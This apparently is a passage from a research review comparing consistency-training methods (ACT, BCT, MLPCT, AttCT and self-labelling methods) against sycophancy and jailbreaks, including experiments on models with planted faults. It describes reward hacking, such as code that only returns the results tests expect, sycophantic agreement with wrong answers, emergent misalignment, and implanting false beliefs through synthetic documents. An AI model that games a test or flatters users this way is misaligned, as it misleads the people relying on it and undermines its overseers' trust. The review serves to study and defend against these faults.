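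ACT trains the model to produce the patched activations by itself. Irpan and colleagues' loss has the form given earlier, except that it squares the L2 distance and takes an average instead of a sum. The clean activations come from the original model, so the target stays fixed throughout training. The average covers all layers, but only the longest run of final tokens that the two prompts share. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, the model's behaviour diverged.

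If the user says "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the question, the shared ending includes the whole question. If the added text comes last, the shared ending may contain only the markers that close the prompt, which leaves ACT much less to match. ACT still reduced jailbreaks that added text at the end.

The researchers compared ACT with BCT on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model that they ran without extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The figures are accurate to within about one percentage point.

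| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

On average, both methods raised the rate from 67% to 77%, but on Gemini only BCT made a clear difference. Accuracy without hints rose slightly on three of the Gemma models after ACT, even though ACT trains only on prompts.

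ACT improved Gemma 2 2B less than half as much as patching every layer did, so the trained activations can't have matched the clean ones closely enough to reproduce the model's clean behaviour. This may be because Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention parameters, not the MLPs. When they trained only the later half of the layers, the rate fell from 64% to 60%, which suggests that sycophancy doesn't arise only late in the model.

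The methods differed more on jailbreaks. On one test with Gemini, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 52.2% with ACT and to 2.9% with BCT. After BCT, the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 73.1% of those in one set, compared with 95.2% after ACT and 98.1% before training.

### Matching answers with diverging activations

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts but appear to change the model differently. Irpan and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 3 4B with each method and tracking both losses in both runs. In the BCT run, the distance between the model's activations on the two prompts rose, though it should have fallen if BCT worked by making the model process them alike. In the ACT run, BCT's loss hardly fell, so the model became little more likely to write the saved clean response. The researchers published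 curves without exact values, so the size of the rise in distance is uncertain.

This is the most direct internal evidence on output smoothing. BCT made the model's answers to the two prompts more similar without making its measured activations more similar, so matching answers after BCT don't show that the model processes both prompts in the same way. This fits the finding by Imran and colleagues that a model can still follow a hint after BCT has taught it not to mention the hint, since the hint must then still affect the model's internal calculations.

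However, the distance counts every difference between the activations, including differences that have no effect on the answer, so its rise doesn't show that the model's knowledge is still divided. For example, a model could have only two activations. It gives the true answer when the first is positive and the false answer when the first is negative. The second records how strongly the user expressed an opinion.

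| Stage | Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt | Distance | Answer to wrapped prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 3.2 | False |
| After training that fixes the answer | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 5.0 | True |
| After training that only removes the opinion | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 3.0 | False |

Training that corrects the answer moves the activations further apart here because the model also represents the opinion more strongly, which might help it discount the opinion. The activations move closer together when training only removes the opinion, but the answer stays wrong.

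The rise may also come partly from the choice of reference. ACT's loss compares the wrapped prompt with clean activations from the original model. If the published curve uses the same reference, any general drift during fine-tuning could raise it. For example, if BCT moves one activation from 0 to 4 on the clean prompt and from 3 to 4 on the wrapped prompt, the two activations now match, but the wrapped one has gone from 3 to 4 away from the original clean value. Measuring both prompts in the trained model would avoid this problem. A control trained on clean prompts alone, like Chua and colleagues', would show how much drift to expect.

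ACT's failure to lower BCT's loss is also weaker evidence than it looks. BCT's loss covers every token of the saved response, so differences in phrasing can affect it more than the choice of answer does. A model could switch from the hinted option to its clean answer and still assign low probability to the saved wording.

### Matching MLPs and attention

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, repeated this comparison on Gemma 3 4B, adding MLP consistency training (MLPCT) and attention consistency training (AttCT):

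$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\big[1-\cos(m^{\text{wrapped}}_{\ell,t},m^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,t})\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,k,t}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(A^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,k,t},A^{\text{wrapped}}_{\ell,k,t})\big]$$

Here $m$ is an MLP activation, $A$ is the attention distribution of head $k$, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both methods keep the MLP parameters fixed and train small additions to the attention parameters. Training therefore has to change how attention gathers information from the wrapped prompt, so that the MLPs receive roughly the same input as they would without the hint.

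Training with any one of the three internal methods also lowered the losses of the other two. BCT mainly reduced its own loss, as in Irpan and colleagues' experiment. But the clean reference again came from the untrained model, so this replication doesn't rule out general drift.

The table shows the biased reasoning rate on exam questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
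|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The internal methods nearly eliminated the effect of the hint, while BCT barely reduced it on most models. This conflicts with the results of Irpan and colleagues, who found that BCT did as well as ACT on both Gemma 3 models. They tried several learning rates for each method and reported the best run, which may explain some of the difference.

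The internal methods worked less well on a separate set of 999 questions from Anthropic, where a score of 50% means no sycophancy. The five models averaged 90% before training and between 79% and 84% after each of the four methods. Training that almost completely removed the effect of a hint on exam questions therefore reduced sycophancy much less on these questions. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned to handle one kind of hint.

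### Transfer between kinds of fault

The study also tested whether training against one fault helped with others. In one of these faults, Gemma's responses begin to resemble emotional distress after users repeatedly reject its work. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B.

| Training | Remaining effect of hints (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Signs of distress (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
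| None | 100 | 49 | 4.5 |
| MLPCT against sycophancy | 4 | 47 | 5.9 |
| BCT against jailbreaks | 42 | 51 | 0.8 |
| BCT against distress | 94 | 87 | 0.5 |

BCT against jailbreaks more than halved the effect of hints, although its training data contained no sycophantic prompts. Oddly, it didn't reduce how often harmful requests succeeded on this test, and BCT against distress nearly doubled that rate. The researchers attribute the increase to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

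Training can therefore carry a way of responding over to very different prompts. But none of these tests measures whether a fact learned in one context becomes available in another, so the transfer isn't evidence that the model's knowledge became more unified.

Internal methods also need matching tokens to compare. As Gautam and colleagues point out, text added at the start of the model's reply doesn't change the activations for the prompt before it. Those activations already match, so training the model to match them teaches it nothing about the added text. BCT still works in this case because it trains on the reply.

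### Do the internal methods share a mechanism?

The researchers ran the original and trained versions of Gemma 3 4B on the same 300 questions with misleading hints. For each training method, they calculated the average change in activations between the two at the final prompt token. They then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

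At layer 13, the changes produced by the three internal methods had an average similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. The change produced by BCT had near-zero similarity to theirs at that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the MLP output at layer 28. Ordinary instruction training also produced a change with little similarity to theirs, so the resemblance between the internal methods is unlikely to be just an effect of fine-tuning.

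The researchers then took questions that the original model got wrong by following the hint and the ACT-trained model got right. When they copied a single activation at layer 26 from the trained model into the original, the original answered 78% of these questions correctly. Copying activations from early layers had little effect. But the trained model may already have chosen its answer by layer 26, so the copied activation might transfer that choice without showing how the model arrived at it.

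In another test, they added each method's average change at one layer, then removed its effect on the residual stream at a later layer. This cancelled nearly all of the change in the answer for all four methods, including BCT. But the test provides little evidence about training, because later layers receive information only through the residual stream, so restoring the stream should restore the original answer whatever the change was.

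The evidence for a shared mechanism among the internal methods is fairly strong, at least for this model and this kind of hint. The contrast with BCT is harder to interpret because BCT did not reduce the effect of hints on exam questions in Gemma 3 4B (see the table of biased reasoning rates). The study may therefore have compared three treatments that worked with one that didn't, rather than two mechanisms that both worked. Repeating the analysis on a model that BCT had made less sycophantic would settle the question. The researchers say they have not established a complete causal mechanism.

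### Probes for truth

Researchers could use a truth probe to test more directly whether consistency training changes what a model represents as true. They would fit the probe before training, then check whether its readings agree across versions of a question, both before and after training. No published study appears to have done this, but related work shows how it could be done and what could go wrong.

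*Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained probes to identify the correct one of four options from a model's activations on clean prompts. It then applied them, without retraining, to prompts that put social pressure on the model. When a user asserted a wrong answer, the model gave in 44% of the time and the final-layer probe found the correct option 35.5% of the time. Under the strongest pressure, the model almost always gave in and the probe was right only 0.5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The probe was probably detecting the answer the model was about to give. A better test of a preserved belief would also probe earlier layers, where the model has not yet settled on an answer.

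*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used layer-by-layer patching and found that the user's opinion enters the final token's residual stream before the model retrieves an answer. Consistency training could therefore keep the opinion out of the stream, or let it in and stop it from affecting the retrieval. Patching a model before and after training could distinguish these two possibilities. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) provides a suitable design. It patches clean activations into a prompt with an opinion to suppress sycophancy, and patches activations from the prompt with an opinion into a clean prompt to induce it.

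The closest before-and-after study with probes is *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026). Laubrock compared six open models before and after ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and tested whether they could judge the truth of statements with and without negation. Probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several of the pretrained models didn't use this information in their answers until after post-training.

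This result came from a different kind of training, but it shows that a model's answers can improve a lot because training changes how the model uses information it already represents. If consistency training works the same way, the model's knowledge may have been unified all along, and only its use of that knowledge was inconsistent. Training can also make answers worse. On a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made the models' answers worse on average, even though probes could still tell the texts apart.

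Some studies use "probe" to mean a question put to the model, which is a different kind of measurement. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) trains models in a number-guessing game to keep their distribution of beliefs close to the one they started with. Because the measured beliefs come from the model's own responses, better scores could reflect smoother outputs. The study does separate contradictions visible to a user from drift in the underlying choice. Extended reasoning reduced visible contradictions in some models, though the researchers suspect it made the underlying choice less stable in simple tasks.

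Even a good truth probe can't show whether a unified belief is correct. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts, standard probes often classified those facts as true. No linear probe could distinguish the most plausible false facts from genuine knowledge.

### Telling one store from two

The transfer test described earlier, in which a model is taught a new fact in one language and tested for it in another, would help show whether the languages share one store of facts or have separate ones. The best measurement would be to alter a fact the model already has, using one version of a question, and check whether the answer to the other version changes too.

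Researchers already have most of the tools for these measurements. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) located neurons associated with particular facts. Editing about four of these neurons could change some of those facts in the model, while editing the same number of random neurons was not enough. *See the Unseen* (2024) examined whether such edits hold when the wording changes.

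Suppose a model answered "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in Swahili when asked for Australia's capital, and consistency training made it answer "Canberra" in both. A researcher could use only the English question to find the relevant neurons, edit them so that the model answers "Melbourne" in English, and then ask again in Swahili. If both languages now use the same store, the Swahili answer should usually change too. If training only corrected a separate Swahili store, the Swahili answer should usually stay "Canberra".

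The researcher would need many questions like this, because a result from one fact is weak evidence. For comparison, they should make the same edits for questions that the model had always answered the same way in both languages. Running the test from Swahili to English as well would show whether the connection works in both directions.

The edit must change the fact without blocking the word "Canberra". Otherwise, it could change the answer in both languages even if the model stored the fact separately for each. To check this, the researcher could ask which Australian city Walter Burley Griffin designed. The edited model should still be able to answer "Canberra".

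*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found pairs of neurons that appear to store the same fact, so that the model can recall it as long as either one is active. Switching off one neuron might therefore leave the answers in both languages unchanged, even if both languages use the same pair. A researcher would have to switch off the neurons separately and together.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a consistency-trained model, and the internal comparisons by von Rad and colleagues were only correlational.

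## Experiments that start from a false answer

Consistency training spreads whatever the target answer contains, including its mistakes. The target was usually right in most experiments so far, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it is wrong. Researchers have come closer to testing this by planting a fault in a model before consistency training, by rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and by teaching a model false facts.

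### Models with a planted fault

Africa and Mani call a model with a deliberately planted fault a "model organism", after the species that biologists study because they are easy to experiment on. They made 108 of them. Five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters each received four faults, with five random seeds per fault, and two 70-billion-parameter models received the same four faults with one seed each. The faults were:

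- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a greatest common divisor (GCD) problem;
- reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only returns the results the tests expect;
- emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on subtly risky financial advice also gives harmful answers on other subjects;
- a spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

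The sycophantic models were trained on about 20 GCD problems. In each one, the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, so the training data contained no false statements. The models still learned to agree with whatever the user proposed. They tended to confirm a user's claim that the GCD of 48 and 18 was 8, for example, although it is 6. On average, they agreed with 77.6% of wrong answers. A model with this habit of agreeing may still work out the GCD correctly when the user offers no answer. The experiment therefore tests whether training entrenches a bad response, and is weaker evidence about settled false beliefs.

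In each experiment, the researchers first planted the fault in a model, then had the faulty model label new prompts using one of the consistency methods, and finally fine-tuned it on those labels. In one case, a Llama model that hacked its reward about 76% of the time wrote three responses to each of 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the researchers kept the response to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. They then fine-tuned the model on these 500 responses and measured reward hacking again.

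Five of the seven methods produce labels in this way:

- Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three responses, as in the example.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an ordinary answer, an answer after step-by-step reasoning, and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the ordinary answer only if GPT-4o mini judges that it matches at least one of the others.
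- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its response from 0 to 5, and trains it on the response with the score attached.

The other two methods, ACT and BCT, compare clean and wrapped prompts directly. The paper reports 602 runs in total, including 80 of ACT and BCT. But the results list 20 runs for each combination of method and fault, which makes 160 ACT and BCT runs and brings the total to 682.

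### Which faults shrank and which grew

ACT and BCT had the largest effects. The table gives the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, and the number of runs in which it became rarer.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (20 of 20 runs) | −48.5 (19 of 20) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (19 of 20) | −17.5 (19 of 20) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (6 of 20) | −13.2 (14 of 20) |
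| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 of 20) | +10.0 (7 of 20) |

The rise in sycophancy after ACT is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a rise after BCT is weaker, because 20 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 13 about a quarter of the time.

The large falls in reward hacking may partly reflect damage to the models. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. On GPQA, a harder four-option test, the BCT models scored 1.5%, which suggests that many of their responses contained no usable answer. A model that often fails to give a usable answer may also be unable to exploit a grader. However, the paper's averages by method conflict with its averages by base model, so the size of the drop in test scores is uncertain.

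The paper's text and tables give two sets of figures for the five label-generating methods. One covers up to 25 runs per method and fault on the smaller models. The other appears to add the two runs on 70-billion-parameter models, which would explain why diverse decoding reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs in the first set but 74% in the second. The table below uses only the smaller models, with figures taken from the paper's comparison with a self-training control, and shows average changes in percentage points.

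| Fault | Self-confidence | Diverse decoding | Multi-view | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2.8 | −27.7 | −2.0 | −11.6 | −1.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.0 | +0.2 | −1.4 | −5.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | +2.2 | −3.9 | +2.5 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | −1.7 | +4.2 | +7.8 | +6.0 | −0.7 |

Across all seven methods and model sizes, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, or 25%. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, and the spurious correlation in half of runs. The paper's significance tests treat these runs as independent, but the same faulty models appear under every method, so the tests somewhat overstate the evidence. Results also varied a lot from run to run. The standard deviations for sycophancy were 12 to 17 points, larger than any of the average changes in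 sycophancy.

The multi-view result is the most relevant to divided belief, because that method trains only on answers that stay the same when the format changes. The method reduced sycophancy in just 20% of runs. This filter removes answers that vary with the format, so it can't remove a habit that the model shows in every format.

Africa and Mani explain the contrast between faults in a similar way. They suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes a different form in each task, while sycophancy is a single strategy, agreeing with the user, that works everywhere. As evidence, they compared the labels that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for the same prompts. The label distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, which fits this explanation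 if larger models hack more coherently. Emergent misalignment, however, fell in all ten. The runs covered only two closely related models with one seed each, too few to establish an effect of size.

### When picking the best answer makes things worse

Several common methods generate a number of responses and train on whichever scores highest. Africa and Mani proved when this makes a fault more common among the chosen responses. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ shows the fault, and let $S_{\max}$ be the highest score among $k$ independent responses to a prompt. Then

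$$P(\text{chosen response is faulty})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

Choosing the best of $k$ responses raises the score. If $\eta$ rises with the score, the chosen responses are faulty at least as often as random ones, and a larger $k$ can only increase this rate. If $\eta$ falls with the score, selection lowers the rate of faulty responses.

Suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random response is faulty half the time. The highest-scoring of three responses has a low score only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so it is faulty with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4, or 57.5%. If the fault were equally common at both scores, choosing the highest-scoring response would not change how often the fault appears.

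Most of the $\eta$ curves that Africa and Mani measured were nearly flat. In one case, reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across groups of responses with different scores. Selection could therefore have changed the labels by only a few points, but some methods changed the trained model by tens of points. The researchers also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for reward hacking on one Llama model. Using a single candidate, which leaves nothing to choose from, reduced reward hacking about as much as using more did.

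Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in distribution: the labels as a whole differ from what the faulty model would normally write, so training on them changes the model whichever candidates the method picks. This is plausible, but they reached it partly by ruling out other explanations, and they say that a full causal account is still missing. The proposition also covers only the chosen labels. A model fine-tuned on those labels can change by more than the labels differ from its usual responses, as the sycophantic model did when it was trained on 20 correct answers and learned to endorse wrong ones.

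### Self-training and instruction tuning

The control in the table above is greedy self-training. The model writes one response to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trains on these responses without scoring or filtering them. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency methods for these faults may therefore come from training a model on its own text, as with the self-training control in Chua and colleagues' experiment. However, diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

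Because the control hardly changed average sycophancy, Africa and Mani attribute the increase under the other methods to selection and scoring. The evidence for this is thin. In comparisons on the same models and seeds, only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control at the 5% level (p = 0.042, before correction for multiple comparisons). The two methods with the largest increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, don't choose between candidates. The measured sycophancy curves were also nearly flat. Africa and Mani acknowledge that the control, unlike most of the methods, never samples at random.

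The starting model mattered more than the method. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training as an assistant, the five label-generating methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. On the instruction-tuned version, they reduced it by 0.2 points. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. This is reassuring for chatbots, nearly all of which are instruction-tuned, but less so for developers who apply consistency training earlier in training. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the instruction-tuned model may already have agreed with nearly every wrong answer after the first phase, leaving little room for its sycophancy to grow.

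### Why earlier experiments found the opposite

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT made ordinary models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between that result and their own to the models' clean answers, the ones given when the prompt contains no opinion. An ordinary model's clean answer is usually sound, so training the model to match it is an improvement. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even in their clean answers, so the training taught them to repeat the fault.

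This explanation follows from how the methods work, but it doesn't fit every detail of the GCD experiment. In the paper's example, the clean prompt only asks for the GCD of 56 and 21 and suggests no answer, so the response can't endorse a wrong one. The response could still contain other traces of sycophancy, since Africa and Mani describe the sycophantic responses as following a rigid template of validation and praise. The loss of general ability after ACT and BCT is another possible cause. To separate these explanations, researchers could grade the clean responses before training and check whether sycophancy rises only in models whose clean responses were faulty.

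The label-generating methods may have strengthened sycophancy even if all their labels were correct. If the new prompts resembled those used to make the model sycophantic, the users' suggestions in them were all correct, and so were the model's confirmations. Training on these confirmations would then reinforce the habit of agreeing, as it had in the first phase.

All four faults were artificial, and the sycophancy came from a very small set of examples about one kind of arithmetic. Sycophancy that develops during a chatbot's normal training may be less uniform and respond differently to consistency training. Africa and Mani also relied on other language models to judge many of the responses, and they did not test models that hide their aims. Their experiments establish that consistency training can worsen an existing fault, but not how often this happens in released models.

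### Training on majority answers

A model can also take its target from a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning then rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one:

$$r(y)=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(y)=\text{majority answer}\big]$$

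As the model changes, so do its votes, and the target moves with them.

At first, on two of three training sets, the model improved on unseen competition problems about as much as a copy trained with correct answers. At its peak, it was about twice as accurate as before training. On the third training set, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of the copy trained with correct answers. But its accuracy collapsed after roughly 400 to 600 training steps.

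As accuracy fell, the reward rose sharply towards its maximum. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. The medical model that said "Yes" to every image had reached the same kind of solution, which is easier to learn than mathematics when the problems are hard.

Even without a complete collapse, a vote can lock in mistakes on particular questions, as in the example with three wordings. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that optimising this reward on a question drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

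Training directly on a small test set was more stable. With only 30 competition problems, the model soon settled on one answer to each and stayed accurate. The update compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem, so once all 32 agree, the differences are zero and the problem has no further effect. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a large training set prevents this, because new problems keep rewarding the model for becoming more consistent. Once the model settles on its answers, the wrong ones also stop changing.

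### When wrong votes cancel out

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on its own majority answers to the test questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which TTRL raised the accuracy of a Qwen model's majority answers on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which should rarely happen if voting only strengthens each question's most common answer.

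Their explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to answer every question. Each training step adds up the gradients from a large batch of questions. In their measurements, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions' gradients caused the rest. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they calculated that the update would still make the correct answer more likely on 82% of these.

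Wrong labels do harm when their errors push the model in a common direction. Let $R$ be the size of the misdirected part of an update, relative to the update that correct labels would have produced. As the batch grows, $R$ approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each set lines up across questions. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection vanishes in a large batch, however many labels are wrong. If 30% of the labels are wrong and their errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct gradients, $R$ is 0.3.

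Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. Reversing up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it. The errors from majority votes resembled random errors on all five models tested. Even so, the model trained with correct answers performed better than the one trained on votes.

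These results all come from mathematics, where a model can go wrong in many unrelated ways. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when a misconception is widely held, or when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate. Consistency training on rewordings could have the same problem. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, ten wordings of the question will produce ten labels with the same error, which would add up instead of cancelling. The experiments didn't include paraphrases, so this remains a prediction.

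Success also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with few examples, with wrong labels, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs. Qwen models, whose pretraining included much more material relevant to the tasks, generally learned skills that carried over to new problems in mathematics and science. Llama models reached high rewards faster but improved less, and their reasoning often didn't support their correct answers. After further pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, a Llama model succeeded where it had failed before. This fits Qiu and colleagues' view that pretraining supplies the real supervision in label-free methods.

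### False facts that hold together

A falsehood can affect much of what a model knows, not just isolated answers. The best evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who used a different training method with no consistency loss. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then turned each description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

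Researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning with two other ways of getting a model to treat a false fact as true. One placed a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt. The other, mechanistic editing, changed selected parameters to replace one fact with another. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often dropped it when challenged. Edited models often picked up one consequence of the fact without the rest. Only the models trained on synthetic documents both applied the fact widely and defended it.

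These false beliefs were hard to change. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, belief fell only slightly. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models usually kept their position, often citing details from the training documents. More reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs either. A Qwen model with the false belief about cakes considered the common advice of 350°F in its reasoning and still chose 450°F.

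Models readily accepted plausible claims, such as invented versions of recent events, but held claims that contradict basic science less firmly. Training on many different kinds of document also spread the belief further than training on paraphrases of the description. This suggests that consistency training on rewordings alone is a weak way to integrate a claim, true or false. A method that also trains on consequences, such as deductive closure training with a false seed, is closer to what Slocum and colleagues did.

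A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to get the same effect without training a separate model for each falsehood. It trained a model on documents that each followed a statement of the relevant facts, so that the model would learn to treat facts stated there as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they gave way more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs from document training did, as one would expect if they were tied to one part of the prompt. The amount of text may also have contributed, since this model saw 200 to 500 documents per fact and the comparison models saw 10,000.

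None of these studies applied consistency training to an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues' model would be an ideal subject because it used a false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected the law in critiques. A researcher could train one copy to match its solutions to its critiques, and another to match its critiques to its solutions. If both copies then gave consistent answers to new questions about orbits, tides and exoplanets, the experiment would show that consistency training can integrate a true belief or a false one, depending on the target.

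### Safeguards

The most obvious precaution is to remove wrong answers from the training targets. This is easy with an answer key, but consistency training is most useful where there isn't one, so a developer would need some other judge. The judge helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the model's, because a judge that makes the same mistakes will accept most of the model's wrong answers.

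Training only on the questions where a model agrees with itself most has the same weakness, because it keeps any question to which the model confidently gives the same wrong answer. This is true even though the collapse did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on only the third of DAPO with the strongest majorities. Checking labels for accuracy also would not have stopped the sycophantic models from learning to agree if the answers they confirmed were all correct. A filter has to test for the fault itself, which for sycophancy means including prompts in which the user is wrong.

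Fixing the targets in advance stops the labels from drifting towards one answer for every question. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them, training stayed stable and worked about as well as before. BCT's saved responses give it the same protection, but fixed labels also preserve the original model's mistakes.

Labels from outside the model are not always safer. Africa and Mani used a separate reward model, trained to recognise good responses, to choose between candidates. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was only 1.5 points. In another test, on reward hacking, they replaced half of the faulty model's labels with labels from a second model. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the fault strengthened the improvement, while labels from a more capable 70-billion-parameter one nearly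 eliminated the improvement. These figures may be unreliable, because the 8-billion and 70-billion arms gave reductions of 19.5% and 24.9% with no labels replaced, when they were the same experiment. The largest reported reduction, 39%, also exceeds the stated starting rate of 22.8%, which would be impossible if both are in percentage points.

A small set of correct answers can be more useful as a check than as training data. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, along with its correct answers, and stopped training when the model's accuracy on it peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on all the other tests. This check catches a general collapse, but a small sample could easily miss errors confined to a few subjects.

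Developers also need to test for faults that the training didn't target. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models help with harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Some of the increase may come from the models regaining the ability to give useful answers after the narrow training that planted the faults. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing again afterwards at the model size the developer intends to release.

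For factual questions, the test should count how many answers are wrong in every version, because averages can improve even when that number rises. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions in two wordings each and get 700 right in both, 100 wrong in both, and 200 right in only one. After training, it gets 820 right in both and 180 wrong in both. Agreement has risen from 80% to 100% and accuracy from 80% to 82%, but 80 more questions now get the same wrong answer in both wordings. A developer who keeps the original model can test it on both wordings and flag the questions where its answers differ.
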